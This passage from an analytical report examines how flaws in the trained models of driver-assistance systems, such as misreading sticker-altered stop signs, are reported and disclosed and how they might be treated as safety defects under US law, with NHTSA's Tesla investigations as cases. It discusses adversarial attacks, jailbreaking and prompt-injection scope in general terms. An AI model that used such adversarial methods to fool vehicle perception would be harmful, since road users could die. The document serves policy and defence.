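Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that they could describe in traditional security terms. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted reports of it. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, accepted reports of it. For hallucination, in which a model makes things up, only one of seven did.

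Four of the five mentions of adversarial inputs put them in scope. But five mentions among 264 companies are too few to show a general policy, and most companies had not addressed the subject. A company may still fix a type of flaw that its policy doesn't mention. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI.

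The reasons for excluding model flaws resemble the replies carmakers and their suppliers gave. Eight companies wanted clearer evidence of harm, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five objected that such flaws were hard to reproduce. OpenAI wrote that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty because nobody can fix them directly. This is a fair reason not to pay for each report, but it doesn't justify refusing them, and OpenAI accepts them through a separate channel.

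The sampled companies sell AI models, applications and development tools, so the percentages don't apply directly to carmakers. Carmakers can't repair a model on their own servers, as a chatbot company can, so they have a greater need for a policy that covers flaws they can't fix quickly.

### Publishing without a full fix

Security researchers normally wait for a fix before publishing a flaw. People who study attacks on trained models often publish without warning anyone, which Spring and colleagues call "zero notification". Neither approach helps much when a dangerous flaw has no complete fix. It makes more sense then to consider who could use the information to reduce the danger and how much it would help an attacker.

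Lohn and Hoffman point out that some flaws stay secret because no patch is possible. The British government, for example, doesn't disclose flaws in software it considers vulnerable by design, because it sees no benefit in fixing just one of them. If governments applied that rule to trained models, they could keep most of the models' flaws secret. But an owner who knows that a car misreads speed limits can switch off the feature that relies on those readings, even if nobody improves the model.

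Full publication, including the altered sign itself, lets other carmakers and researchers repeat the test immediately and makes the result hard to dismiss. Lohn and Hoffman favour publishing working demonstrations, because defenders need them for testing and most would be of little use in a real attack. This is reasonable for a demonstration that makes wipers start on a dry day, but much riskier for an altered stop sign, because anyone with a printer might be able to copy the design, and even an attack that usually fails could kill someone.

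Delaying disclosure of a flaw is worthwhile while someone is using the time to protect people, for example by retraining the model, adding a map check or preparing to disable the feature. Once the maker has decided to leave existing cars as they are, further delay only keeps the owners uninformed. Some carmakers' terms would still require delay until a repair is complete.

For a flaw that could cause a crash, it is usually best to publish only partial detail. The researcher describes the failure publicly but gives the altered sign only to the carmaker, the supplier and any other carmaker that uses the same model. The 2025 study of false signs did nearly the reverse. It described the method but hid the brands, which at least made it harder for an imitator to pick a target.

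If a researcher publishes only some of the details, outsiders can't check her claim and the maker can dismiss it more easily. Withholding details also protects less against experts than against imitators. In the cases CERT/CC knew of in 2020, creating an adversarial input took between a few seconds and a few weeks on ordinary computers. To make her claim easier to trust, the researcher can ask a coordinator or an independent laboratory to repeat her test and publicly confirm the result. She should also set a date to review what she has withheld, since the maker may by then have switched off the feature or replaced the model.

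## Whether a model flaw is a safety defect under US law

Under US law, a recall depends on whether the vehicle has a safety defect. A flaw in a trained model, such as one that makes a car misread signs, can be a safety defect even if the carmaker refuses to call it a security vulnerability. Ordinary driving errors fit the legal test fairly well, as do errors that an inattentive driver will predictably miss. The law is unsettled on errors that someone causes on purpose, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign. NHTSA drafted criteria for judging attacks in 2016, but it left them out of the final text and doesn't appear to have published a replacement.

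### Equipment, defect and unreasonable risk

NHTSA can order a recall over a defect only if it shows that the product is a motor vehicle or motor vehicle equipment, that it has a defect, and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Its September 2016 enforcement bulletin explains how it applies this test to automated driving technology, from lane-keeping assistance to fully self-driving cars (NHTSA, 2016). NHTSA can act even if no federal safety standard exists for the technology.

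A trained model should easily qualify as equipment. NHTSA counts software as equipment, including updates and the "data used to operate computers" in the vehicle. It didn't mention trained models, but the numbers a model has learned are data that a computer uses to interpret images. A supplier has its own duty to report safety defects in its equipment, so a company like Mobileye couldn't leave reporting entirely to the carmakers that buy its cameras.

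Establishing a defect is harder. Under *Wheels*, a 1975 appeals court decision about wheels that broke on General Motors trucks, NHTSA can rely on a component's record of failures without explaining why it fails. The court held that a component is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". The number only has to be more than trivial and can be a small share of the total. The court also considered how often comparable parts fail, how much the part matters to safe driving and how severe the harm is.

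The approach in *Wheels* suits trained models well because nobody can look inside one and find the flaw. If a car keeps braking for shadows on open motorways, NHTSA can count the incidents and leave the maker's engineers to explain them.

But every AI model makes some mistakes, just as every car skids sometimes. In a 1988 case known as *X-Cars*, the government lost to General Motors over compact cars that skidded under braking. NHTSA cites the decision for the point that whether a vehicle has a defect may depend on how its failure rate compares with that of similar vehicles. A carmaker could use the same comparison to defend an AI model that misreads signs no more often than its rivals' models do.

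If NHTSA knows the root cause of a hazard, it doesn't have to count failures. For software, it maintains that a defect then exists "regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures". This clearly covers a phone app that doesn't check who owns the car. NHTSA hasn't said whether a gap in the training data, such as too few pictures of signs in snow, would count as the root cause of a model's error, though most people would call it the cause.

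NHTSA's legal support for this rule is also weaker than it looks. The agency cites *Carburetors*, a 1977 decision about General Motors carburettors that could cause engine fires. General Motors had admitted that the carburettors were defective and disputed only whether the defect was related to safety. The decision is therefore good authority on how small a risk can be unreasonable, but weaker authority for finding a defect in something that has never failed on the road.

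The last step is to assess future risk, and *Carburetors* is the most useful case for this. The court said that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries could be too many when the defect was clearly dangerous, even if the expected number was falling. It reasoned that the law exists to prevent serious injuries, so NHTSA needn't wait for them to happen.

In *Pitman Arms*, also from 1977, the same court considered a steering part that could break and leave the driver without control. NHTSA draws two rules from the case. Some defects, including those that cause a loss of control, are safety-related however few people they are likely to hurt. And a defect that is systematic and common in a class of vehicles is an unreasonable risk on its face, so the maker has to show otherwise. The second rule could matter a great deal for a trained model, because every car with the same version has the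 same flaw. Whether the first rule applies is more debatable. Steering towards oncoming traffic, as a car did in Keen Lab's test, is close to a loss of control, but a driver whose car misses a stop sign can still brake.

When NHTSA weighs a risk itself, it considers the component involved, the likelihood, frequency and severity of the hazard, and any known root cause. It may give less weight to a low frequency if the hazard is serious. It published no formula, so two careful officials could reach different conclusions about the same model.

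### Whether the bulletin still stands

The bulletin is guidance and doesn't have the force of law. NHTSA can revise it without notice, and it gives nobody a right they can enforce against the agency. The statute and the court decisions bind carmakers, but a carmaker can dispute NHTSA's reading of them.

NHTSA's 2016 bulletin was still on the Department of Transportation's website in June 2026, after three changes of president, with no notice of withdrawal. This suggests that NHTSA still accepts the bulletin, although current officials might not apply every sentence of it.

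### Errors that nobody intends

An ordinary driving error, such as braking for a bridge's shadow, raises no special legal difficulty because it happens in normal operation, without anyone interfering with the car. The dispute would be about how often the error happens, how dangerous it is and whether competing cars do better.

In *Wheels*, the court held that normal operation includes abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, such as poor maintenance, and that the law also protects owners who are careless or don't follow the manual. NHTSA applies the same reasoning to automation. If a system lets the driver hand over control but doesn't adequately allow for the driver being distracted when they must take it back, the system may itself be an unreasonable risk.

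This weakens Tesla's defence that Autopilot is only for fully attentive drivers, because a maker is still responsible for inattention it can predict, even if the manual warns against it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order recalls, tends to emphasise both the driver's inattention and the maker's responsibility for it. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), in March the board blamed two fatal crashes on drivers who had relied too heavily on driver assistance, but it also recommended that NHTSA regulate such systems. NHTSA hadn't responded by midyear.

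NHTSA also warns that if a maker's failure to provide secure updates creates a safety risk, the agency may treat that risk as a defect that requires a recall. The maker of an outdated model, such as the one in the older cameras that misread McAfee's signs, therefore can't assume that improving its next product is enough. NHTSA would still have to show that the old model's errors pose an unreasonable risk.

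### The five factors that NHTSA dropped

As with the Jeep flaw, the absence of past incidents is weak evidence that nobody will deliberately mislead a model. NHTSA (2016) addressed this problem in the draft bulletin it published in April, five months before the final version.

In the draft, NHTSA proposed to consider five factors when deciding whether a cybersecurity vulnerability was a safety defect:

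- how much time had passed since someone discovered the flaw
- how much expertise an attacker would need
- how easily an attacker could learn how the system works
- how wide the window of opportunity for an attack was
- how specialised the attacker's equipment had to be

NHTSA meant these factors to help it estimate the probability of an attack, even when nobody had documented one. A confirmed attack could be further evidence, but NHTSA considered it foreseeable that hackers would try to exploit a flaw. Its example was a weakness in a car's Wi-Fi or infotainment system that let someone access the brakes or steering remotely. This closely matched the Jeep flaw that had led to a recall nine months earlier.

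The factors are sensible, but NHTSA didn't explain how to weigh them or even whether some of them count for or against finding a defect. For example, more time since discovery gives attackers longer to learn about a flaw, but could also suggest that they aren't interested or show that the maker has been slow to respond.

NHTSA also wrote in the draft that failures must come from the vehicle itself "rather than the driver or the road conditions" to count as a defect. This wording would have helped carmakers, because they could argue that an altered sign is a road condition, like ice. The comparison works only if the sign would fool most cars. If competing cars and human drivers read it correctly, the failure looks much more like a fault in the car that misread it. UC Irvine's tests showed that attacks that work on one car often fail on another, so a maker may find it hard to blame the road.

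The final bulletin omits both the five factors and the sentence about road conditions. NHTSA received 35 public comments, some of which asked it to study software and cybersecurity further. It decided to limit the bulletin to automated driving and promised later guidance on cybersecurity, but warned that makers' legal duties still applied to cybersecurity. Omitting the two parts of the draft doesn't necessarily mean that NHTSA rejected either one. It had cited *X-Cars* for the point about road conditions, and a carmaker can still cite that case.

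The postponement also left unanswered a question from a member of the public, who had asked whether NHTSA could still act on a defect after someone had reported it to the government as a cyber threat under a 2015 information-sharing law. NHTSA's chief counsel replied in *16-002006 Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (Hemmersbaugh, 2016) that the agency would discuss this in its response to comments, but the final bulletin put off the whole subject. Carmakers might worry that sharing information about a flaw could lead to a recall, and car owners that it could prevent one.

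More than ten years later, NHTSA doesn't appear to have published the promised guidance. Its voluntary 2022 guidelines don't provide a test for when a vulnerability becomes a defect.

### Why easily stolen cars weren't recalled

The strongest objection to treating a car's misreading of an altered sign as a defect is that a criminal causes the harm, not the car. NHTSA seemed to accept a version of this argument in 2023, when it declined to require a recall of Kias and Hyundais that were unusually easy to steal.

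The affected Hyundai and Kia cars had no immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. Only 26% of the two brands' 2015 models had one as standard, compared with 96% across other makers, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues; SRS Keeps NHTSA Apprised*. Thefts rose sharply in 2021 after a video spread on TikTok, and many of the thieves were teenagers who then crashed. In February 2023 NHTSA linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. Safety Research & Strategies, which campaigned for a recall, counted 132 crashes and 44 deaths in news reports up to October 2023.

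In April 2023 California's attorney general and those of 16 other states asked NHTSA to order a recall. They argued that the cars violated the federal theft-protection standard and, separately, that a car young teenagers could drive away had a defect that created an unreasonable risk.

NHTSA replied in June that, at that time, it had found neither a safety defect nor a breach of a standard. It used the phrase "criminal actors" about the theft standard, whose test procedure doesn't involve breaking into the steering column. It attributed the safety risk to "unsafe use of a motor vehicle by an unauthorized person" who had first done significant damage to the car, but it did not say that a crime can never reveal a defect.

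NHTSA said the thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars were a matter for law enforcement (Fortune, 2023). The two makers offered a free software update for about 8.3 million cars, but as a service campaign rather than a recall. Service campaigns have no reporting requirements, and Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the public couldn't track how well this one worked. The states later got a stronger remedy without NHTSA. In a settlement with 35 attorneys general, Hyundai and Kia agreed to fit new anti-theft hardware to about seven million cars by March 2027, according to CBT News' *Hyundai, Kia agree to retrofit 7 million U.S. vehicles to curb thefts*.

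By contrast, NHTSA asked for a recall over the Jeep flaw, even though nobody had been hurt and taking over a Jeep by hacking it is also a crime.

| | Jeep, 2015 | Kia and Hyundai, 2023 | Altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel | Owner | Thief | Owner, using driver assistance |
| Attacker's contact with the car | Remote, by mobile network | Physical damage | None |
| Known deaths | None | At least eight, by NHTSA's count | None reported |
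| NHTSA's response | Asked for a recall | Declined to require one | No public decision |

Who was driving explains the difference better than the number of deaths, which can't explain it because the recalled cars were the ones with no known victims. A stranger could interfere with the Jeep while its owner was driving it normally, whereas the Kia's owner was elsewhere and the thief chose how to drive. But people outside the stolen cars also died, and they had no more control over the thief than a Jeep driver would have over a hacker.

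On this reading, the case of the altered sign is closer to the Jeep case than to the Kia thefts. The owner is driving lawfully, nobody has damaged the car, and the car makes the dangerous error. Neither of the reasons NHTSA gave in the Kia letter fits these facts. A carmaker could still argue that altering a sign is a crime for the police to deal with, as NHTSA said of the thefts.

*Wheels* doesn't settle the point, because the foreseeable abuse in that case was by owners, not strangers. But its reasoning seems to extend to interference by strangers if the maker can predict it, and NHTSA warned carmakers about altered signs in 2022. The two earlier cases don't settle the point either, because Fiat Chrysler recalled the Jeeps while denying that they had a defect, and NHTSA's letter about the Kias and Hyundais left the agency free to change its mind.

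### A fleet that misreads an altered sign

Whether a flaw is a safety defect can depend heavily on how likely an attack is, as an invented example shows. A carmaker has sold 500,000 cars that stop for stop signs while a driver supervises. Eight months ago, researchers told the carmaker that in tests on a closed site, the cars missed a certain altered stop sign half the time. Nobody knows of a crash at such a sign.

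Suppose 40 of these cars pass each altered sign before someone replaces it, and the model misses the sign in 20 of them. Drivers catch 19 of those errors, so one car runs the stop sign. If one in 50 cars that run the sign crashes, the alterations cause an average of one crash for every 50 altered signs.

| Altered signs per year | Expected crashes per year | Expected crashes in ten years |
|---|---|---|
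| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 10 |
| 500 | 10 | 100 |

Under the final bulletin, the model is equipment. There is no record of failures on the road, so NHTSA would have to argue that failures on a test site count or that it knows the root cause. If the maker's engineers found that the training data contained too few damaged signs, and that adding more prevented most of the errors, NHTSA could reasonably call the shortage the root cause and find a defect before anyone crashes.

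The risk step then depends on which row of the table is right. With 500 altered signs a year, the risk is plainly unreasonable. With five, NHTSA could expect one crash in ten years, and it could cite *Carburetors* to argue that even this is too many, since a crash at a junction can kill. With none, altered signs pose no risk. But nobody in *Carburetors* disputed that more fires would happen, whereas this carmaker would certainly dispute that anyone will alter a sign, and NHTSA would have no past attacks to cite in reply.

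The draft would have given NHTSA five factors to use in place of that missing number. The table shows how they apply before and after the design of the altered sign becomes public.

| Factor in the draft | Design secret | Design public |
|---|---|---|
| Time since discovery | Eight months | Eight months or more |
| Expertise | High | Low, because attackers can copy the design |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted | Attackers have the detail they need |
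| Window of opportunity | Wide, because signs stand unguarded | Wide |
| Equipment | Standard | Standard |

While the design stays secret, the factors point in different directions and NHTSA could defend either decision. After publication, nearly all of them point towards a defect, because an attack has become more likely even though the car hasn't changed. This gives a researcher another reason to withhold the design at first, since publishing it could create the risk that justifies the recall. The maker also has a reason to act before the design leaks.

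The draft would not have guaranteed a recall even then. NHTSA would first have had to accept that a misread sign is a cybersecurity vulnerability, which Mobileye's executives would deny. The maker could also have relied on the sentence about road conditions.

The number of crashes also depends on the example's other assumptions. If drivers caught only 15 of the 20 errors, there would be five times as many crashes. In a robotaxi with no driver, there would be 20 times as many, so even five altered signs a year would cause two crashes. A maker can estimate these figures from tests and driving records, but it has no good way to estimate how many people will alter a sign.

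Suppose the same fleet's model also misses one unaltered stop sign in 100,000, and the cars pass ten million stop signs a day. That is 36,500 misses a year. If drivers again catch 19 out of 20, the cars run 1,825 stop signs and have 36 or 37 crashes. Vandals would have to alter 1,825 signs a year to cause as many crashes.

NHTSA could pursue these ordinary errors without deciding whether a criminal is to blame, though it would still need to compare the cars with competitors' cars. A researcher who reports that a car misreads an altered sign might therefore strengthen her complaint by including test results for ordinary signs in poor condition.

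### Rules and bills that could change the test

NHTSA can also require a recall if a vehicle fails a federal safety standard, without proving a defect. This power is currently little help with flaws in driving models, because the standards mostly concern physical parts. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to let driverless cars omit brake pedals. Covington notes that these cars would still have to stop within the required distance, but the brake standard doesn't address whether a car brakes when it should.

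NHTSA plans to write standards for that kind of decision. The Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules describes objective, repeatable tests of specific driving abilities and gives October 2026 as the date for a first request for public comment. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies.

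In September 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation also promised the first safety standards for the competence of automated vehicles (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). The national AV strategy itself creates no new binding obligations (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*).

The certainty of a fixed driving test would help everyone, but a test with clean signs wouldn't show how a model handles altered ones, and a maker might train its model to do well on the test. The Kia and Hyundai thefts show how a narrow standard can hinder enforcement. When Safety Research & Strategies (2023) asked why NHTSA hadn't acted more forcefully, a spokesperson replied that the theft standard didn't define "normal activation" of the engine. The duty to recall a defective vehicle is separate from the duty to meet a standard, so passing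 a driving test wouldn't protect a maker from a defect finding, though it might make NHTSA more reluctant to seek one.

Two bills in the House of Representatives would change vehicle safety law, but neither seems likely to settle when an attack reveals a defect. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act has far more support. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 48 to 1 in May 2026, and its supporters hope to add it to a larger transport bill, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating the larger bill in mid-September. The act would make NHTSA review its standards every four years and would allow recall notices by email, according to ASA's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee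 Passes Motor Vehicle Modernization Act* (2026). Covington's summary of the act also lists a study of how to get more recalled cars repaired. None of these changes would alter what counts as a defect.

The SELF DRIVE Act would affect driving models more directly, but it has much less support. A subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar a company from selling an automated driving system without a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system won't create an unreasonable risk. The company would have to state the criteria it used to judge the system's performance and explain how the system obeys traffic laws and responds to objects it is likely to encounter.

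These requirements could make a later defect decision easier. If a company had claimed that its robotaxi recognises damaged stop signs and the robotaxi failed to do so, NHTSA could compare the claim with the evidence. However, the company would have to give NHTSA the safety case only on request. The bill also doesn't cover driver assistance, so it wouldn't apply to any of the production cars in the sign and lane tests described earlier.

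A safety case would also have to include a plan for cyberattacks, unauthorised intrusions and false control commands. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't break into the car or send it a command, so a company could argue that its plan needn't cover such stickers. The bill doesn't change the definition of a defect, so NHTSA would still have to decide under existing law whether a misread sign is the maker's responsibility.

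## How US regulators investigate driving software

NHTSA needs evidence before it can treat a flaw in a driving model as a safety defect, and it gets most of that evidence from crashes and complaints. Once it opens a case, it can demand a maker's camera footage, test results and training data. It is much less likely to notice a flaw that hasn't hurt anyone yet, such as a model misreading a sign when someone puts stickers on it.

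### From a complaint to a recall order

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation handles most of this work. The usual stages are as follows.

| Stage | What NHTSA does | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Reads owner complaints, crash reports, makers' data and news stories | Usually with no further action |
| Preliminary evaluation | Asks the maker about similar incidents and any design changes | NHTSA closes the case or upgrades it |
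| Engineering analysis | Demands more detailed data and may test vehicles | NHTSA closes the case, the maker recalls, or NHTSA requests a recall |
| Recall request | Asks the maker in writing to recall the vehicles | The maker agrees or refuses |
| Initial decision | Publishes its case and hears the maker and the public | NHTSA drops the case or makes a final decision |
| Final decision | Orders a recall | The maker complies or goes to court |
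| Recall query | Checks whether a recall covered the right vehicles and worked | NHTSA closes the query or seeks more action |

A maker can end the process at any stage by agreeing to a recall, and most do so long before NHTSA issues a formal order. But the airbag supplier ARC Automotive refused a recall request in 2023, and NHTSA issued an initial decision against it later that year.

NHTSA normally conducts an engineering analysis before it seeks a recall, but it asked for the Jeep recall in 2015 without one. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters story, however, calls the analysis a required step.

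### What companies must report after a crash

For most defects, NHTSA can rely on owners' complaints and on makers' early warning reports about deaths, injuries and claims. The early warning reports work poorly for driving software. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA explains that the reports arrive only quarterly and don't identify vehicles with automation. Makers also don't have to include a death unless somebody alleges a defect.

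NHTSA issued a standing order in 2021 that requires named companies to report certain crashes individually. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For driver assistance, it covers only systems that can steer and control speed at the same time.

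| Worst result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Property damage only | No report | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |

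The order covers suppliers such as Mobileye and NVIDIA as well as carmakers. If several companies know about the same crash, only one has to report it, unless another has different information.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. They also had to report driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and every crash involving an automated driving system. NHTSA defends the amendment's longer deadline by saying that its own follow-up often didn't begin for several days. That is a fair reason to spare companies from filing reports on weekends, but it also shows that the agency tends to respond slowly.

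The deadline for reporting a crash runs from when the company learns of it, which can be long after the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, gives two examples from a federal investigation of Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed the data collection to report crashes.

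Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their cars remotely to be required to look for crashes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source and in any form. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that never looks receives no information. A company with good monitoring may also appear to have more dangerous cars because it learns of more of its crashes.

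NHTSA gives similar warnings about the figures on its web page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far these travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. This is a serious gap when the flaw is in a trained model, because the legal argument may depend on whether the model fails more often than its competitors' models.

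The order also doesn't require reports of near misses. If a car drives past a stop sign without stopping and hits nothing, the maker doesn't have to report it. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for industry. It said it also uses owner complaints and news reports to find problems.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the name of the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still sees all three, but outsiders need them to tell whether two crashes involved the same model. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road rarely are.

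These redactions affect some of the most serious crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla reported that driver assistance was on but withheld details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published a month later, identifies further deaths in similarly redacted records. The records establish that the system was on during these crashes, but not that it caused them.

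NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, the proposal may require companies to report more types of incidents, as well as their fleet sizes and mileage. Mileage would be the most useful addition because it would let NHTSA and outsiders compare companies' crash rates.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

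The standing order led directly to one of NHTSA's most important investigations of a driving model, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is Tesla's most advanced driver assistance system, but despite its name, the driver has to supervise it. It relies entirely on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can blind.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), after finding four such crashes in companies' reports. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

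NHTSA opened the case without any owner complaints. Its list of the complaints behind the case, *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), contains only the word "None". Without the standing order, NHTSA might have learned of these crashes only through the news or much later. The crashes also show that a few incidents can be enough to open a case that covers millions of vehicles.

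NHTSA closed the preliminary stage after 17 months, on 18 March 2026, with a second document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA learned of seven from companies' crash reports or the media and two from Tesla's own information. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system didn't detect that its cameras were impaired, or didn't warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

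On the same day, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document raises the estimated number of vehicles to 3,203,754, partly by adding newer model years. It also lists six more recent incidents that may be related, which NHTSA has not yet analysed.

In 2024 NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 it was describing the defect as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The later version is easier to investigate because NHTSA can check whether the car detected the problem and warned the driver in time, without having to decide how well a camera should see through fog.

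Tesla had already been working on an update to the part of the software that detects poor visibility. Tesla began this work on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

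The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD switched on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

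After the upgrade, Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that NHTSA had found the system fails to warn drivers. NHTSA's own conclusion was more cautious, stating that the available data "raise concerns". An engineering analysis can still end without a recall.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA sent its first detailed questions for the engineering analysis on 2 July 2026. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests, several of which show how an investigator can examine a trained model without being able to read what it has learned.

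NHTSA asks how many examples Tesla used to train and test two versions of its software for detecting poor visibility, and how many of these showed fog, glare or dust. It also asks for the number of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms, and for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the system. A shortage of foggy examples could be the root cause NHTSA needs to argue that there is a defect without counting failures.

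In another request, NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. Trained detectors often have this trade-off. If Tesla makes the detector less sensitive to harmless glare, drivers get fewer needless warnings, but it may also fail to warn them when the cameras can't see.

NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla softened its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 by changing the colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. There may be a good explanation, since drivers learn to ignore warnings that come too often. NHTSA has asked for any studies of how the change affected safety.

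In one request, NHTSA has asked for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded, even if it sounds damaging. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras.

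The letter also lists 15 public statements about FSD by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, he praised a video of a driver making espresso while the car drove. NHTSA asks whether each statement accurately describes what the system can do. If Tesla encouraged drivers to relax, it would find it harder to argue that it couldn't foresee their inattention.

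For every relevant update, Tesla must say whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, explain why. This makes it harder for the company to fix a defect silently through an ordinary software release. The request also covers changes Tesla expects to make in the next 120 days.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would have to continue for more than 13 years to reach that maximum, so the daily fine alone is a weak threat to a company of Tesla's size. NHTSA can also ask a court to compel an answer.

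As of early December 2026, more than two years into its investigation, NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a recall or closed the case.

### The earlier Autopilot investigation

An earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot went through every stage up to a recall. NHTSA opened it in August 2021 after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles and sent them an update with more controls and warnings to keep drivers attentive.

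NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 reported crashes and kept 467 for analysis. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the update had worked. It was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the new software, and soon asked Tesla about 20 of them. Part of the remedy also required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Some crashes would happen even with a good remedy, so these don't prove the update was useless. To judge its effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates before and after the update, which again requires mileage data.

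The Autopilot recall dealt with inattentive drivers and didn't require Tesla to make its models better at recognising a parked fire engine. The visibility case also centres on the information the car gives its driver. In both, NHTSA has avoided setting a standard for how accurate a model's perception must be. This is a practical way to make driver assistance safer, but it can't work for a robotaxi without a driver.

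### How long investigations take

| | Autopilot | FSD in poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation opened | August 2021 | October 2024 |
| Engineering analysis opened | June 2022 | March 2026 |
| Time between the two | 10 months | 17 months |
| Recall | December 2023 | None by early December 2026 |
| Time from opening to recall | 28 months | At least 25 months |

Investigating a complex system carefully takes time, and a rushed investigation could lead to a remedy that doesn't work. But Tesla changes its software far more often than NHTSA reaches a decision, so by the time investigators understand one version, most owners may be using another. NHTSA then has to find out whether the new version still has the flaw, which is one reason it asked about so many updates in its July letter.

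The delays extend beyond Tesla. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2023 that NHTSA's defects office was missing its own targets for completing investigations on time. In 2025, Reuters reported that more than a quarter of NHTSA's employees were leaving under the Trump administration's incentives to resign. That figure covers the whole agency, so it doesn't show how many defect investigators left or how many of the remaining ones can analyse a trained model.

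The workload is also large, because NHTSA staff have to find the few crashes that share a cause among thousands of reports. In its supporting statements, NHTSA estimates that the standing order will bring in 3,704 first reports a year about driver assistance and 5,425 about automated driving systems. Together that is about 25 a day, not counting updates and owner complaints. NHTSA calls the driver assistance figure a high estimate.

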